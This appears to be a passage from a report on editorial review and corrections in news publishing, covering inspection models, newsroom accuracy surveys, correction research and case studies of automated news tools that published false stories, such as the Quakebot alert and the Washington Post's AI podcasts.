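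The screen distinguishes between items, so the all-or-nothing rule is no longer a good guide. Reading the flagged fifth takes about 29 minutes per error removed, so it can be worthwhile even when errors are far too minor to justify a full review.

*A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) classified 58 papers on inspection from the preceding four decades. Thirty-two of them, including Lindsay and Bishop's, assumed that inspectors never make mistakes. Only 19 allowed for both kinds of mistake, passing a bad item and rejecting a good one. The survey notes that this literature doesn't distinguish human inspectors from machines, since both appear in the equations as error rates.

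*The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (Ballou and Pazer, 1982) questions how steady those rates are. It distinguishes "predictable" inspectors, whose error rates are known and constant, from "erratic" ones, whose performance varies at random. Human readers fit neither description, because their performance depends on what the pipeline sends them.

### Readers whose detection rate changes

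People miss more errors when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier visual search experiments, miss rates rose from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent when researchers made the targets rarer and changed nothing else. The searchers could still tell targets from distractors about as well, but they were more reluctant to say that a target was there. Radiologists and airport security officers showed similar patterns to novices.

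Looking for a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase is different from looking for a false sentence, so the size of the effect may not carry over. If the direction does, adding one check would lower the detection rate of the next, and the model doesn't account for this. For example, entry review leaves source errors in only 6 items out of 1,000, so the volunteer may be less likely to suspect one when she reads the drafts.

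*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by one research team to reduce these misses, including having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers were told whether they had been right, but it also caused more false alarms. An operator could try something similar by planting known errors among the drafts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting errors to measure how many the reviewers catch, which would also give the association a measured value for *q*.

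A reviewer's workload also affects how much a check is worth. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a person approving the actions of a coding agent. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for a set number of requests, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20 percent. When the set number was 50, the safest policy sent 72 percent of actions for review and let 22 percent of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action for review let 39 percent through. This result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan didn't test on people. Still, if a reviewer tires badly enough, extra requests will do harm beyond some point, and a model with a constant *q* can't capture that effect.

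### Defects that fade and customers who don't notice

Classical inspection theory also assumes that a defect stays detectable as the product moves down the line. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) argues that in long processes the evidence fades with every step, whether the process is a production line or an AI model's chain of reasoning. The paper is about finding which step caused a failure rather than catching the failure before release, but Singh and Pawar saw the same fading in their financial reports. If the evidence fades equally at every step, spacing the checks evenly gives the best worst-case result.

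Early checks look better once the amount of reading is counted. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) studied an agent that builds a document in stages and a person who, after a few of those stages, reviews everything written so far. Since each review takes longer than the last, they proved under their assumptions that the gaps between reviews should never shrink. They tested this with three reviews over ten stages, using a language model in place of the person. When the agent built web pages, reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 gave an average quality of 7.74 out of 10, against 6.58 for reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9. When it wrote summaries of related research, the early and late schedules scored almost the same, but the late one required far more reading.

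This gives some support for plan review, which the five-quantity model leaves out. But Luo and Ding's proof doesn't determine how much work should follow the last review, and they suggest putting that review at the very end for finished documents.

Of the common assumptions that Mandroli and colleagues list, the one that fails most clearly for news is that customers judge the quality of a product perfectly. Someone who buys a faulty washing machine finds out and sends it back, so the manufacturer pays for the defect and has a reason to inspect. A resident who reads, wrongly, that the library will close in May may believe it. If the association counts only the errors that people report, it will underestimate the harm from the others, and its calculation will lead it to check too little.

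## How well editing and correction work in human newsrooms

Newspapers edited and corrected their work for generations before automating any of it, and researchers have measured the results since the 1930s. Their studies provide a baseline for automated pipelines and real values to replace some of the invented ones in the worked example. However, there is little evidence on *q*, the share of errors that an editor catches before release.

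### Surveys of the people in the stories

Researchers usually measure a newspaper's accuracy by asking the people it wrote about. Mitchell Charnley introduced this method in the United States in 1936. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that he clipped 1,000 articles from three local newspapers and asked the people cited in them to look for errors. A table reproduced on Jonathan Stray's website lists 591 stories for Charnley's study and shows that 46 percent had at least one error. In the table's seven later surveys, which run up to 2005, the share ranges from 41 to 61 percent.

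Since 1967, researchers have distinguished factual errors, such as a wrong name or date, from subjective errors, where the reporting is technically correct but misleading. A residents' newsletter could get every fact right and still make a subjective error by giving four paragraphs to one angry speaker and one line to the council's vote.

Scott Maier, a journalism professor and former reporter, ran the largest of these surveys, which covered regional newspapers in the United States. According to American Journalism Review, the research took place in 2002 and 2003. Maier published it in 2005, and he and his colleagues repeated it in Switzerland and Italy in 2008.

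| | United States | Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Stories sent to sources | 4,800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stories returned | 3,287 (68%) | 504 (50%) | 154 (15%) |
| Stories with a factual error | 48% | 60% | 52% |
| Stories with a subjective error | 46.5% | 55.5% | 55.8% |
| Average severity of factual errors (1 = minor, 7 = major) | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Porlezza and Russ-Mohl report elsewhere that 61 percent of the American stories had at least one error of either kind. The Italian column is only a rough indication because so few Italians replied. Porlezza and colleagues also warn against ranking the countries, since Swiss sources may simply be stricter.

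The most common factual errors in both the American and Swiss papers were misquotations and wrong headlines. Sources said the paper had misquoted someone in 21 percent of the American stories and 26.5 percent of the Swiss ones. Wrong numbers turned up in about one story in eight in both countries. People rated most of these mistakes fairly minor. The Swiss minded most when a paper got their name wrong, which they rated 3.6 out of 7.

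Sources complained most often about missing information. They said 28 percent of the American stories and 34.5 percent of the Swiss ones left out something essential. This fits gatekeeping theory's prediction that reviewers are better at fixing what is in a draft than at noticing what is missing. The support is weak, though, because people in the news probably always want more of their own side included.

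### Where the errors came from

In the surveys, sources most often attributed the errors to the reporter not understanding the subject. They blamed misinformation from a source for only about 1 percent of the flawed American stories and 2 percent of the Swiss ones. Taken at face value, these answers mean that nearly all the errors were generation errors.

But the people answering were the sources. Someone who gives a reporter a wrong figure in good faith will see nothing wrong when it appears in print. Porlezza and colleagues cite two German studies of earlier stages in news production that suggest source errors matter much more. Breiden found in 2002 that most factual errors in news agencies' use of press releases were already in the releases, and that the agencies mostly handled the material accurately. In 1999 Baerns found that about 90 percent of the news from agencies was correct, but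 that newspapers multiplied the errors in the rest instead of fixing them.

The two sets of findings can both be right. The surveys covered local stories by named reporters, who have many chances to make mistakes as they interview people and take notes, while the agencies in Breiden's study were rewriting documents. The newsletter agent also rewrites documents, so the German studies are probably the better human comparison for it. They are a reason not to dismiss entry review, since the newspapers Baerns studied were a later gate and let the agencies' errors through.

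### Disputes over what counts as an error

The surveys count as errors whatever sources say is wrong. Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, tested how often reporters agreed. He sent stories from two newspapers in San Jose, California, to the people cited in them, got 270 back, and showed the complaints to the 47 reporters responsible. The reporters disputed 78 percent of the 200 errors claimed, not counting those in headlines, which reporters don't usually write.

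They accepted 46 percent of the claimed factual errors but only 5 percent of the claimed subjective errors. That makes about 44 accepted errors in 270 stories, so at most 16 percent of the stories contained a mistake that both sides recognised. Tillinghast concluded that much of what people perceive as error is "a difference of opinion."

Reporters have their own reasons to deny mistakes. Those over 35 accepted 40 percent of the claims against them, while younger reporters accepted 14 percent. Tillinghast argued that age and experience shouldn't have made much difference if the sources had simply been wrong.

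Other features of source surveys hide errors. Sources can judge only the parts of a story they know about, and one of the early surveys found that people were less critical of reporters they knew personally. A small study that didn't rely on sources had similar results. Porlezza and colleagues report that researchers in Ireland checked 54 newspaper items themselves in 2009 and found only 25 without errors.

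The subjective figures are therefore best read as measuring how often people dislike their coverage. The factual figures are better evidence, because even if the San Jose reporters were right in every dispute, nearly half the factual complaints were justified, and all of them concerned stories the newspapers had already published.

### Copy desks and what happened without them

The surveys count the errors that remained after editing, but calculating the share of errors that editors catch also requires the number in the drafts. If half of all published stories contain a mistake, editors may have removed 90% of the errors from error-filled drafts or only 10% from fairly accurate ones. No study seems to have isolated the effect of editing on accuracy. Researchers could do so by sending a random half of a newspaper's drafts through the copy desk, where copy editors check language, consistency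 and facts, and then having independent checkers count the errors in both halves.

The American papers had fewer factual errors than the European ones, and Porlezza and colleagues suggest editing as one of several possible explanations. American stories traditionally passed at least two full-time editors before publication, while European reporters tended to read each other's work. But readers, languages and expectations also differed between countries, so the 12-point gap can't be used to estimate the effect of the extra editors.

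Several newspapers have removed or cut their copy desks, but no one systematically counted errors before and after to measure the effect. In the mid-1990s, a few regional American papers moved their copy editors into reporting or production teams. John Russial, a journalism professor and former newspaperman, recalled in a 2017 article for Poynter that too many mistakes then appeared in print, headlines got worse, and some of the papers soon began to rebuild their desks, though he gave no error counts.

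The Washington Post went from about 75 full-time copy editors in early 2005 to 43 in mid-2008. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Copy Editing Equation* (2009) reports that the paper's ombudsman, who handled readers' complaints, linked the cuts to a rise in errors. The Orlando Sentinel's ombudsman had done the same in a similar column almost two years earlier. But newspapers were also losing reporters in those years, which left the rest with more work. Some of the extra errors may have come from tired reporters, which would raise *b*, the number of generation errors, without changing *q*.

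Cuts to copy editing were widespread. According to Poynter, an annual survey by the American Society of News Editors counted 10,676 people in the copy-editing category in 2002 and 5,675 in 2012. The category also included layout editors and online producers. The New York Times eliminated its separate copy desk in 2017, and the Texas Tribune laid off its own in 2023.

In the closest thing to a controlled study, Justin Martin and Ralph Martins counted the corrections that five newspapers printed in the year before and the year after handing copy editing to an outside company or a parent company's staff. According to the American Press Institute's summary, corrections rose at one newspaper, fell at another and didn't change at the other three. Across all five, corrections of numerical errors fell from 312 to 259, and corrections of times and dates rose from 151 to 178.

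This is some evidence against the common belief that only editors who know the town can catch errors in stories about it. It doesn't show that editing makes no difference, because all five papers still had editors. Printed corrections are also a poor measure of error. Newspapers correct so few of their mistakes that a change in how often readers complain could easily hide a change in accuracy.

### Fact-checking at Der Spiegel

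The German weekly Der Spiegel takes checking further than almost any other publication. Its checking and research department had about eighty full-time jobs in 2010, compared with sixteen fact-checkers at the New Yorker, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Inside the World's Largest Fact Checking Operation* (2010). The checkers specialised by subject, and the one who handled medical stories was a former doctor. They generally helped writers with research from Monday to Wednesday and checked the finished articles on Thursday and Friday. Axel Pult, the department's deputy head, said the relationship with the writer became more adversarial once checking began.

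Verification Handbook's *Organizing the newsroom for better and accurate investigative reporting* describes how a checker first compares the draft with the research material the writer hands over. The checker then looks for further sources that are independent of one another. The first step could expose a mistake like the one the newsletter made about the library, but only the second would expose one like the Mill Road figure.

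The department's head told Digiday that a University of Hamburg paper counted 1,153 corrections by his checkers in one 2008 issue. Professional writers had produced those drafts, often with the same checkers' help, so the number suggests that a lot of material needs fixing before release. Calculating a detection rate would also require a count of the errors the checkers missed, and the total counts a misplaced comma the same as a false accusation.

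The checkers also missed a very serious case. In December 2018 the magazine disclosed that Claas Relotius, who had won a leading German reporting prize four times, had been reporting falsehoods, and he resigned. MediaPost's *'Der Spiegel' Story On Rural America Isn't Fact-Checked, Loaded With Inaccuracies* (2018) noted that this was embarrassing for a magazine famous for its checking. Checking that starts from the writer's own material is presumably weakest when the writer invents that material, particularly private conversations or scenes that no second source witnessed.

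Few publishers could afford eighty checkers for one magazine. Even Der Spiegel can't check all the articles it now publishes each day, according to the Online News Association's *Enhancing Fact-Checking with AI at Der Spiegel*, and its fact-checking department has been testing an AI system to take over routine checks.

### Errors that editors add

In the worked example, an editor who introduced a mistake into just over 3 percent of sound items cancelled out the benefit of her corrections. Newsrooms have no measured figure for this rate, but according to American Journalism Review, most reporters have a story about a copy editor who put an error into their text without checking with them.

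Tillinghast's reporters were less consistent about whether editors cause errors. When asked about the usual causes, 56 percent said editors cut too much out of stories and 51 percent said editors changed the wording too much. But when they discussed specific mistakes they admitted, they ruled out editors as a cause.

Headlines are the best evidence that an editing desk adds errors, because copy editors write them at many newspapers. Sources called the headline wrong on 15 percent of the American stories and 27 percent of the Swiss ones. Some of those complaints must be differences of opinion, and a newspaper would need headlines even if no one checked its stories. Still, an editor who writes headlines is producing text as well as reviewing it, and that text also needs a second reader.

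Russial argues for a separate copy desk mainly because it is independent. An editor who assigned a story and shaped it with the reporter wants it to succeed, while a copy editor sees it fresh and can ask awkward questions. A former New York Times copy chief likewise says in the Center for Journalism Ethics' *As copy desks vanish, 'the stakes are higher' for newsrooms* that without a copy desk, everyone who touches a story has a stake in it. For the same reason, the volunteer who approved the agent's plan on Monday may not be the best person to read its draft on Thursday.

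Maier says error rates fall markedly when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and when newspapers hold reporters and editors accountable for mistakes. Neither measure requires an extra editor, but he gives no figures.

### Impressions of quality

There is better experimental evidence that readers notice editing. The American Press Institute's *The value of copy editing* describes an experiment by Fred Vultee, a professor who had spent 25 years as a newspaper editor. He took eight poorly edited articles that news organisations had published and copy-edited them for grammar, style, clarity and organisation. He then gave 119 students four edited and four unedited articles each.

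The students rated the edited versions higher on all four of his measures. Professionalism rose from 10.2 to 12.8, organisation from 12.4 to 14.5, and writing from 11.6 to 14.2. Value, which included whether such stories were worth paying for, rose from 7.5 to 8.8 on a scale from 1 to 24. The effect may not hold for everyone. NewsLab describes two experiments in which students thought less of an article with ten grammatical errors, but a sample recruited online showed no significant difference.

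Vultee measured readers' opinions of the articles, not the articles' accuracy, which most readers can't judge from the page. When a person writes the copy, bad grammar might warn an editor that the writer was also careless with facts. A language model writes grammatical sentences even when its facts are wrong, so the volunteer doesn't get that warning.

### From 1,220 flawed stories to 23 corrections

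Maier also studied whether newspapers corrected their errors after publication. He used ten newspapers from the same research project and counted only factual errors, which left less room for argument. The sample contained 3,600 stories, and about 69 percent of the sources replied. They reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers printed corrections for 23 of those stories, or just under 2 percent, and none of the ten corrected more than 4.2 percent, Slate reported in 2007.

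Only about one source in ten had reported the mistake to the newspaper. Maier explains in Nieman Reports that many of the rest thought it was too small to bother with, while others expected a correction to do little good or feared that the paper would retaliate.

Complaining made little difference. The newspapers corrected four of the 130 stories whose sources said they had complained, or about 3 percent. They also corrected 19 of the other stories, a little under 2 percent. The surveyed sources for those 19 had not complained, so someone else must have spotted the errors.

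Some refusals were probably justified, since the reporters in San Jose disputed just over half of the factual complaints they saw, but that can't explain why newspapers ignored 97 percent. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) reports Maier's other suggestions, that sources may not have known whom to tell and that journalists were reluctant to admit mistakes in public. In 2009, the Washington Post's ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few from 2004, and wrote that staff could neglect such requests "with little consequence." Yet surveys found that most American editors and reporters believed a detected error always led to a correction.

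News organisations that try harder to correct their mistakes publish more corrections. The New York Times printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, by which time it was publishing a phone number and an email address for complaints every day. After National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy, its corrections page gained almost as many entries in one month as in the previous two years. Neither organisation is likely to have suddenly become so much less accurate. A publisher with a long list of corrections may just be better at finding its mistakes.

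In the worked example, the volunteer and her readers eventually found half of the 70 errors, which did as much good as preventing 14. At the newspapers' rate, they would correct only one or two, which would do as much good as preventing about half an error. Even if the newspapers had made a correction for every complaint from a source, in addition to the other 19 corrections, they would have corrected only about 12 percent of the flawed stories.

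### Whether readers see a correction and believe it

A correction helps only the people who see it, and many readers of the original story won't come back to it. Saving Journalism's *What Happens When The NYT and The New Yorker Make Mistakes* criticizes the New Yorker for adding vague notes to the ends of articles after most of their readers have left. This is one newsletter's observation, not a measurement of how many readers see the notes. Some news sites change or delete the text without a notice, so even readers who return may not learn that what they read was wrong. The newspapers in Switzerland and Italy had no corrections columns when Porlezza and colleagues wrote.

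Experiments on correction usually avoid this problem by showing participants the correction, which then generally works, at least partly. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 results and found a moderate effect on belief, with a correlation of 0.35, where 0 would mean no effect. The effect was much weaker for real-world misinformation (0.14) than for claims researchers had made up for the experiment (0.48). Political claims were harder to correct than health claims.

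"Continued influence" is psychologists' term for the effect that false information still has on people's thinking after a correction. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections don't quite eliminate the effect of misinformation, although the average remaining effect was very small (a correlation of 0.05).

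For publishers, the conditions under which corrections work matter more than their average effect. A correction worked better when it came from the source of the error, which favours newspapers that correct themselves. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well if people had heard the claim several times, if it came from a credible source, or if time had passed before the correction. A newspaper's errors often meet all three conditions. The newsletter's errors would meet at least the last, since a resident who reads on Friday that the library will close may hear nothing more until the next issue.

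Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work on some kinds of misinformation. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) answer critics of their earlier meta-analysis, which found that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. The dispute concerns scientific questions, and few residents are likely to resist a correction saying that the library is staying open.

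### The price of admitting a mistake

One experiment measured both belief and trust after a news organisation retracted its own story. About 2,860 Americans saw a mock Twitter feed with a false report from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) that a Canadian had become an executioner for the Islamic State. Some participants then saw the CBC retract the story, some saw an outsider question it, and a control group saw neither. In the control group, 63 percent thought the claim was accurate, compared with 53 percent of those who saw only the outsider's criticism and 19 percent of those who saw only the retraction.

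The retraction improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs by 0.86 points on a four-point scale. It also reduced their trust in the CBC, but only by 0.11 points on a scale of the same length. The participants knew little about the CBC and answered immediately, so the experiment can't show how long-standing readers would feel about their own newspaper a month after a retraction.

Journalists can also reduce trust in the news when they correct other people's claims. In two experiments in Chile with 1,472 participants, *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* found that political fact-checks reduced false beliefs but made people trust the news less and see the media as more biased. Those readers may have resented criticism of politicians they liked, which is different from reacting to a newspaper's own error.

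A publisher can't avoid the loss of trust by keeping quiet, because the people in a story often know about the mistake. In Maier's American survey, the more errors sources found in a story, the less credible they considered the newspaper (a correlation of −0.33). This doesn't prove that errors cause distrust, since people who already dislike a newspaper may look harder for faults, but it gives some reason to think that keeping quiet can also reduce trust. For the residents' association, telling 3,000 people that the library isn't closing would almost certainly be worth a small loss of trust.

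### Coverage, delay and help from outsiders

Editors can look at every item, while corrections only address errors that someone reports. But publishers often leave gaps in editing too. Russial surveyed 155 American newspapers and found that only half always copy-edited the stories they put online. Of the newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, a quarter never copy-edited them. Partial editing can still cover a far larger share of stories than the 2 percent of flawed stories that the newspapers Maier studied corrected.

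Editing delays publication, which was one of the New York Times's reasons for cutting its layers of editors. Relying on corrections lets a publisher release an item immediately, but any error misinforms readers until it is corrected, and the longer that takes, the less the correction seems to help. For publishers who can't wait, Maier suggests "back editing", in which an editor reads every item soon after it goes online. This would limit the delay before a correction to an hour or two, and it wouldn't depend on readers to complain. It would suit a web page better than the newsletter, since the volunteer can't take back an email.

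Newsrooms depend heavily on outsiders to correct errors, but the surveys suggest that outsiders notice far more errors than they report. When a researcher mailed them copies of stories and a questionnaire, they identified 1,220 flawed stories. The same people had sent the newspapers 130 complaints, so the newspapers could have learned of nine times as many flawed stories by asking.

A publisher can ask for corrections before release. The volunteer could send the library item to the council's clerk on Wednesday and ask for any factual errors to be marked, and the clerk would probably spot the mistake in a minute. This check would be less useful for the Mill Road item if the clerk reviewing it was the one who misplaced the decimal point. The volunteer should also expect requests for kinder wording and could reasonably decline most of them, as the reporters in San Jose did.

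## Newsroom failures where trusted inputs were published without review

The American newspapers in Maier's survey had editors, and sources still found factual errors in about half of their stories. Some publishers have since automated part of their output, using inputs they had good reason to trust, such as a government earthquake feed or their own reporters' articles, and published the results without anyone reading them first. Several of the resulting mistakes were absurd enough to make the news, so there is a fair amount of detail about how they happened.

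### The 1925 earthquake

On 21 June 2017, the US Geological Survey (USGS) emailed its subscribers an alert about a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in the Pacific, about ten miles from Santa Barbara, California. A minute later, at 4:52 p.m., the Los Angeles Times published a story on its website and tweeted about it. Quakebot, a program the newspaper had used for about five years, wrote the story by copying the figures from the alert into a template.

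The earthquake had actually happened on 29 June 1925. When researchers at the California Institute of Technology were correcting its location in the historical records, the USGS email system changed the year to 2025 and sent out the update as a new event.

The Times had about as good a source on earthquakes as it could have chosen, but a quick look at this alert would have raised doubts. According to Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday* (2017), the subject line gave a date eight years in the future. Millions of people should also have felt a quake of that size, yet nobody was tweeting about it. The false quake never appeared on the USGS website, according to CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*, and the agency's alert emails carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them.

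Accounts differ on whether anyone at the newspaper reviewed the story before publication. The Times tweeted that its algorithm "automatically writes stories" from USGS alerts, and it described its deleted tweet as "automated". But a spokesperson told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews each Quakebot post before it is published. If an editor reviewed this one, the review took a minute at most, which is closer to approving an action than to editing.

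The newspaper corrected the story unusually fast, updating it at 4:55 p.m., three minutes after publication, to tell readers that the report was wrong. The USGS took about an hour to email a correction to its subscribers. It then began requiring a person to confirm such alerts, so the main reported change was at the source rather than at the newspaper.

The Sacramento Bee had a similar failure in March 2026. One Monday evening, the USGS system registered several earthquakes in northern California that hadn't occurred. The agency quickly withdrew them, but the Bee's earthquake bot had already turned them into posts. According to SFist's *Sacramento Bee's AI-Generated Earthquake and Wildfire News Needs Some Work* (2026), those posts were still online later that week, with links to USGS pages that no longer existed. The newspaper apparently had no process for passing on the agency's correction.

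That Wednesday the wildfire bot reported a fire in Ventura County, California, that didn't exist. It seems to have confused Ventura with Valencia County, New Mexico, where a 500-acre fire had just broken out. Cal Fire, the state's firefighting agency, saw the report and alerted the newspaper, which removed it and blamed a "system error" involving data from the National Interagency Fire Center. It's unclear from that explanation whether the federal data already had the wrong county (a source error) or the bot misread it (a generation error).

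The two bots were producing dozens of posts a day. Their disclaimer used to end with the joke "No human journalist was harmed in this experiment." The new version says journalists created, reviewed and edited the templates, which is different from reviewing the posts.

### Missing mascots in Ohio

In August 2023 Gannett, the largest newspaper company in the United States, began publishing automated reports of high school sports from a supplier, Lede AI. The system takes results from ScoreStream, a service where fans often enter the scores. It sorts each game into a scenario, such as a blowout or a late comeback, and produces the report by filling in a template written for that scenario rather than using a language model.

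Jay Allred, the company's co-founder, said in On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle* that one person had written every word of the templates and two others had checked them, so the output was "accurate as long as the data is accurate". This is a clear argument for input-only curation.

One soccer report in Gannett's Columbus Dispatch opened by saying that Worthington Christian had beaten Westerville North 2-1, but where each team's mascot belonged, it printed the name of an unfilled template field in brackets and capital letters. Other stories had two opening paragraphs that gave the same facts in slightly different words. Allred blamed bugs in custom code that his small company had written in a hurry for the Gannett launch. People had checked the templates, and nobody has suggested that the score was wrong. The fault was in the code that combined the template with the score,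 and anyone who read the first sentence of the finished story would have seen it.

The Dispatch's ethics page required staff to verify AI-generated content before using it. Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023) reports that Gannett didn't answer when asked whether its newsrooms had reviewed the reports.

Readers on social media mocked the stories, particularly the phrase "close encounter of the athletic kind". A person had written the phrase, and it had been in the system for years. The programme's host, Micah Loewinger, found it or something similar in more than 140 articles from that year on Richland Source, the Ohio news site Allred runs. An editor who read one match report might have let the phrase pass as a weak joke, since it became ridiculous mainly through repetition. A reviewer has to compare many outputs to catch that kind of fault.

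Gannett paused the project in every local market using it. According to KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*, the Dispatch also added notes to several stories saying it had corrected errors in "coding, programming or style". Lede AI deleted the phrases people had mocked. Allred agreed with Loewinger that automation can turn one small mistake into 150, and said it could have done real harm if the stories had been arrest reports.

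### Headlines shortened on the phone

Apple's notification summaries used even better source material. When an iPhone has several alerts from one app, a language model can merge them into one short message. For news apps, the inputs were headlines from publishers such as the BBC and the New York Times, whose journalists had already done the reporting and editing.

In December 2024, the week Apple's AI notification summaries launched in Britain, some BBC News users saw the headline "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple and reported an earlier example from the New York Times app, where the feature had summarized news of an International Criminal Court arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister as "Netanyahu arrested". The BBC couldn't verify the screenshot of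 that summary, which came from Ken Schwencke, the journalist who had created Quakebot.

Two more false alerts followed on one day in January. One summary described the darts player Luke Littler as world champion when he had only won his semi-final. Another stated that "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the underlying story appears to have been about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player. The other items in the Littler summary were accurate, as they had been in the Mangione one, so readers had no obvious reason to doubt the false line.

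Nobody could have edited these messages in the ordinary way. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* explains that most people's summaries were probably unique, because each phone combined whichever alerts had arrived on it. The BBC could not approve the text that appeared under its name, and it learned of mistakes only when someone sent in a screenshot.

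Apple didn't respond to the December complaint until January, when it promised an update to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics said that wasn't enough. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* reported that a later summary of a Washington Post alert wrongly included "Pete Hegseth fired". Apple then switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps, which the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called a rare U-turn.

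The summaries returned in July 2025 in a test version of Apple's next operating system. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that Apple said it had improved them, made them optional, and put them in italics with a label. According to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*, news was the only category with a warning, in red, that summarising might change a headline's meaning and that users should verify the information. This leaves review to readers, who have to open the original alerts to verify a summary and by then hardly need the summary.

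Software can also cause harm by adding something inappropriate to an accurate article. In 2020 Microsoft let go dozens of contract journalists who had chosen and edited stories for its MSN news pages, and relied more on automation. In October 2023 its news service carried a Guardian article about the death of a young woman in Sydney, and its software added a poll asking readers to guess whether the cause was murder, an accident or suicide. Some readers blamed the Guardian for the poll. The Guardian complained to Microsoft, which removed automated polls from news articles. Vetting the Guardian as a source would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with its article.

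### Podcasts made from the Post's own articles

In December 2025 the Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast", in which two AI hosts discuss roughly four stories chosen to suit the listener. All the material came from the Post's own journalism. Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product, told Chappell (2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized podcasts*) that one language model turned each story into a short script and another checked the script for accuracy. According to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*, the product team had also built an algorithm to score the podcast on qualities including factual accuracy and attribution.

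Within 48 hours, Post staff had found invented quotes, misattributed quotes and sources' opinions presented as the newspaper's own. Tani (2025), in *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, reports that the head of standards called the errors "frustrating for all of us". Another editor wanted the Post to withdraw the podcast immediately.

The company already knew about the problem. Tani (2025) revealed in *'Iterate through'* that people had judged between 68 and 84 percent of the scripts unfit to publish in three rounds of internal testing. Those figures aren't error rates, because testers were told to fail a script whenever they were in doubt and could presumably fail it for style as well as facts. Still, the internal review concluded that small changes to the model's instructions were unlikely to help much, but the product review team recommended releasing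 the podcast with a label warning listeners of possible errors.

People reviewed a sample of the output and found the faults, but the Post released the podcast despite their verdict, and listeners got new scripts that only software had checked. A spokesperson defended this as the normal way to develop a digital product, with a public test version before the full launch. The newsroom's union replied that the Post corrects errors in its stories and asked why it should hold the podcast to a lower standard. In the days after the launch, the Post kept the podcast available and advised listeners to check it against the original articles.

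The podcast is the best test here of whether good sources are enough. The Post controlled all of the inputs, which were its own articles, and its reporters and editors had presumably checked the quotes in them. Yet some of the podcast's quotes did not appear in those articles. The automated check didn't stop them, which fits the earlier evidence that a second model often misses the same errors as the first.

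### Choosing a supplier instead of reading the copy

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times published a summer reading list that included books that didn't exist. The list was part of Heat Index, a supplement from King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the supplement. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI to produce the list. Readers noticed that they couldn't find some of the books.

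The Sun-Times said the list went into the paper "without review from our editorial team", according to *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's running list of such cases (Tobitt, 2026). It also admitted it hadn't told readers that the section came from another company. The newspaper relied on King Features, which relied on a freelancer, Buscaglia, who relied on an AI tool. King Features had a strict rule against using AI to create content, but Buscaglia didn't disclose that he had used it. Nobody seems to have looked up the titles, which would have taken a few minutes in a library catalogue.

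King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia. The Sun-Times removed the section from its electronic edition and changed its policy to require licensed material to meet its editorial standards and carry a label showing where it came from. The Inquirer's editor said the paper was looking for better ways to vet supplements. King Features already had a policy, so a policy about standards will help only if someone reads the supplement.

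In November 2023, the technology site Futurism found that some of the people credited with Sports Illustrated's product reviews were not real. One reviewer's photograph was for sale on a site for AI-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher, Arena Group, had licensed the reviews from AdVon Commerce.

Arena denied that AI had written the articles. It said AdVon had assured it that people wrote and edited all of them, and that AdVon used software to detect plagiarism and AI-written text. Two people told Futurism that AI had produced some of the content. Arena accepted that AdVon's writers had used invented names, and it removed the articles and ended the partnership. The invented names are therefore the only error both sides acknowledge. Arena said it was already reviewing the supplier when the story came out, but reading the reviewers' biographies and searching for their names would have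 been quicker.

Checking who supplied an article can sometimes reveal problems that reading it doesn't. In April 2026 an editor at the Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written opinion column that had seemed normal to him. He became suspicious only when the author sent an invoice under a different name. He then found that the author's social media links were dead and the photograph was AI-generated, and he pulled three more columns with similar signs before they were published.

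### Who noticed, and how much the cases can prove

Outsiders exposed most of these mistakes, as gatekeeping theory would predict. Californians knew that the ground hadn't moved, Cal Fire knew where the fires were, and the BBC knew what it had reported. The Post is a partial exception, because its own journalists flagged the mistakes. They had an advantage few reviewers have, because they and their colleagues had written the articles the podcasts covered.

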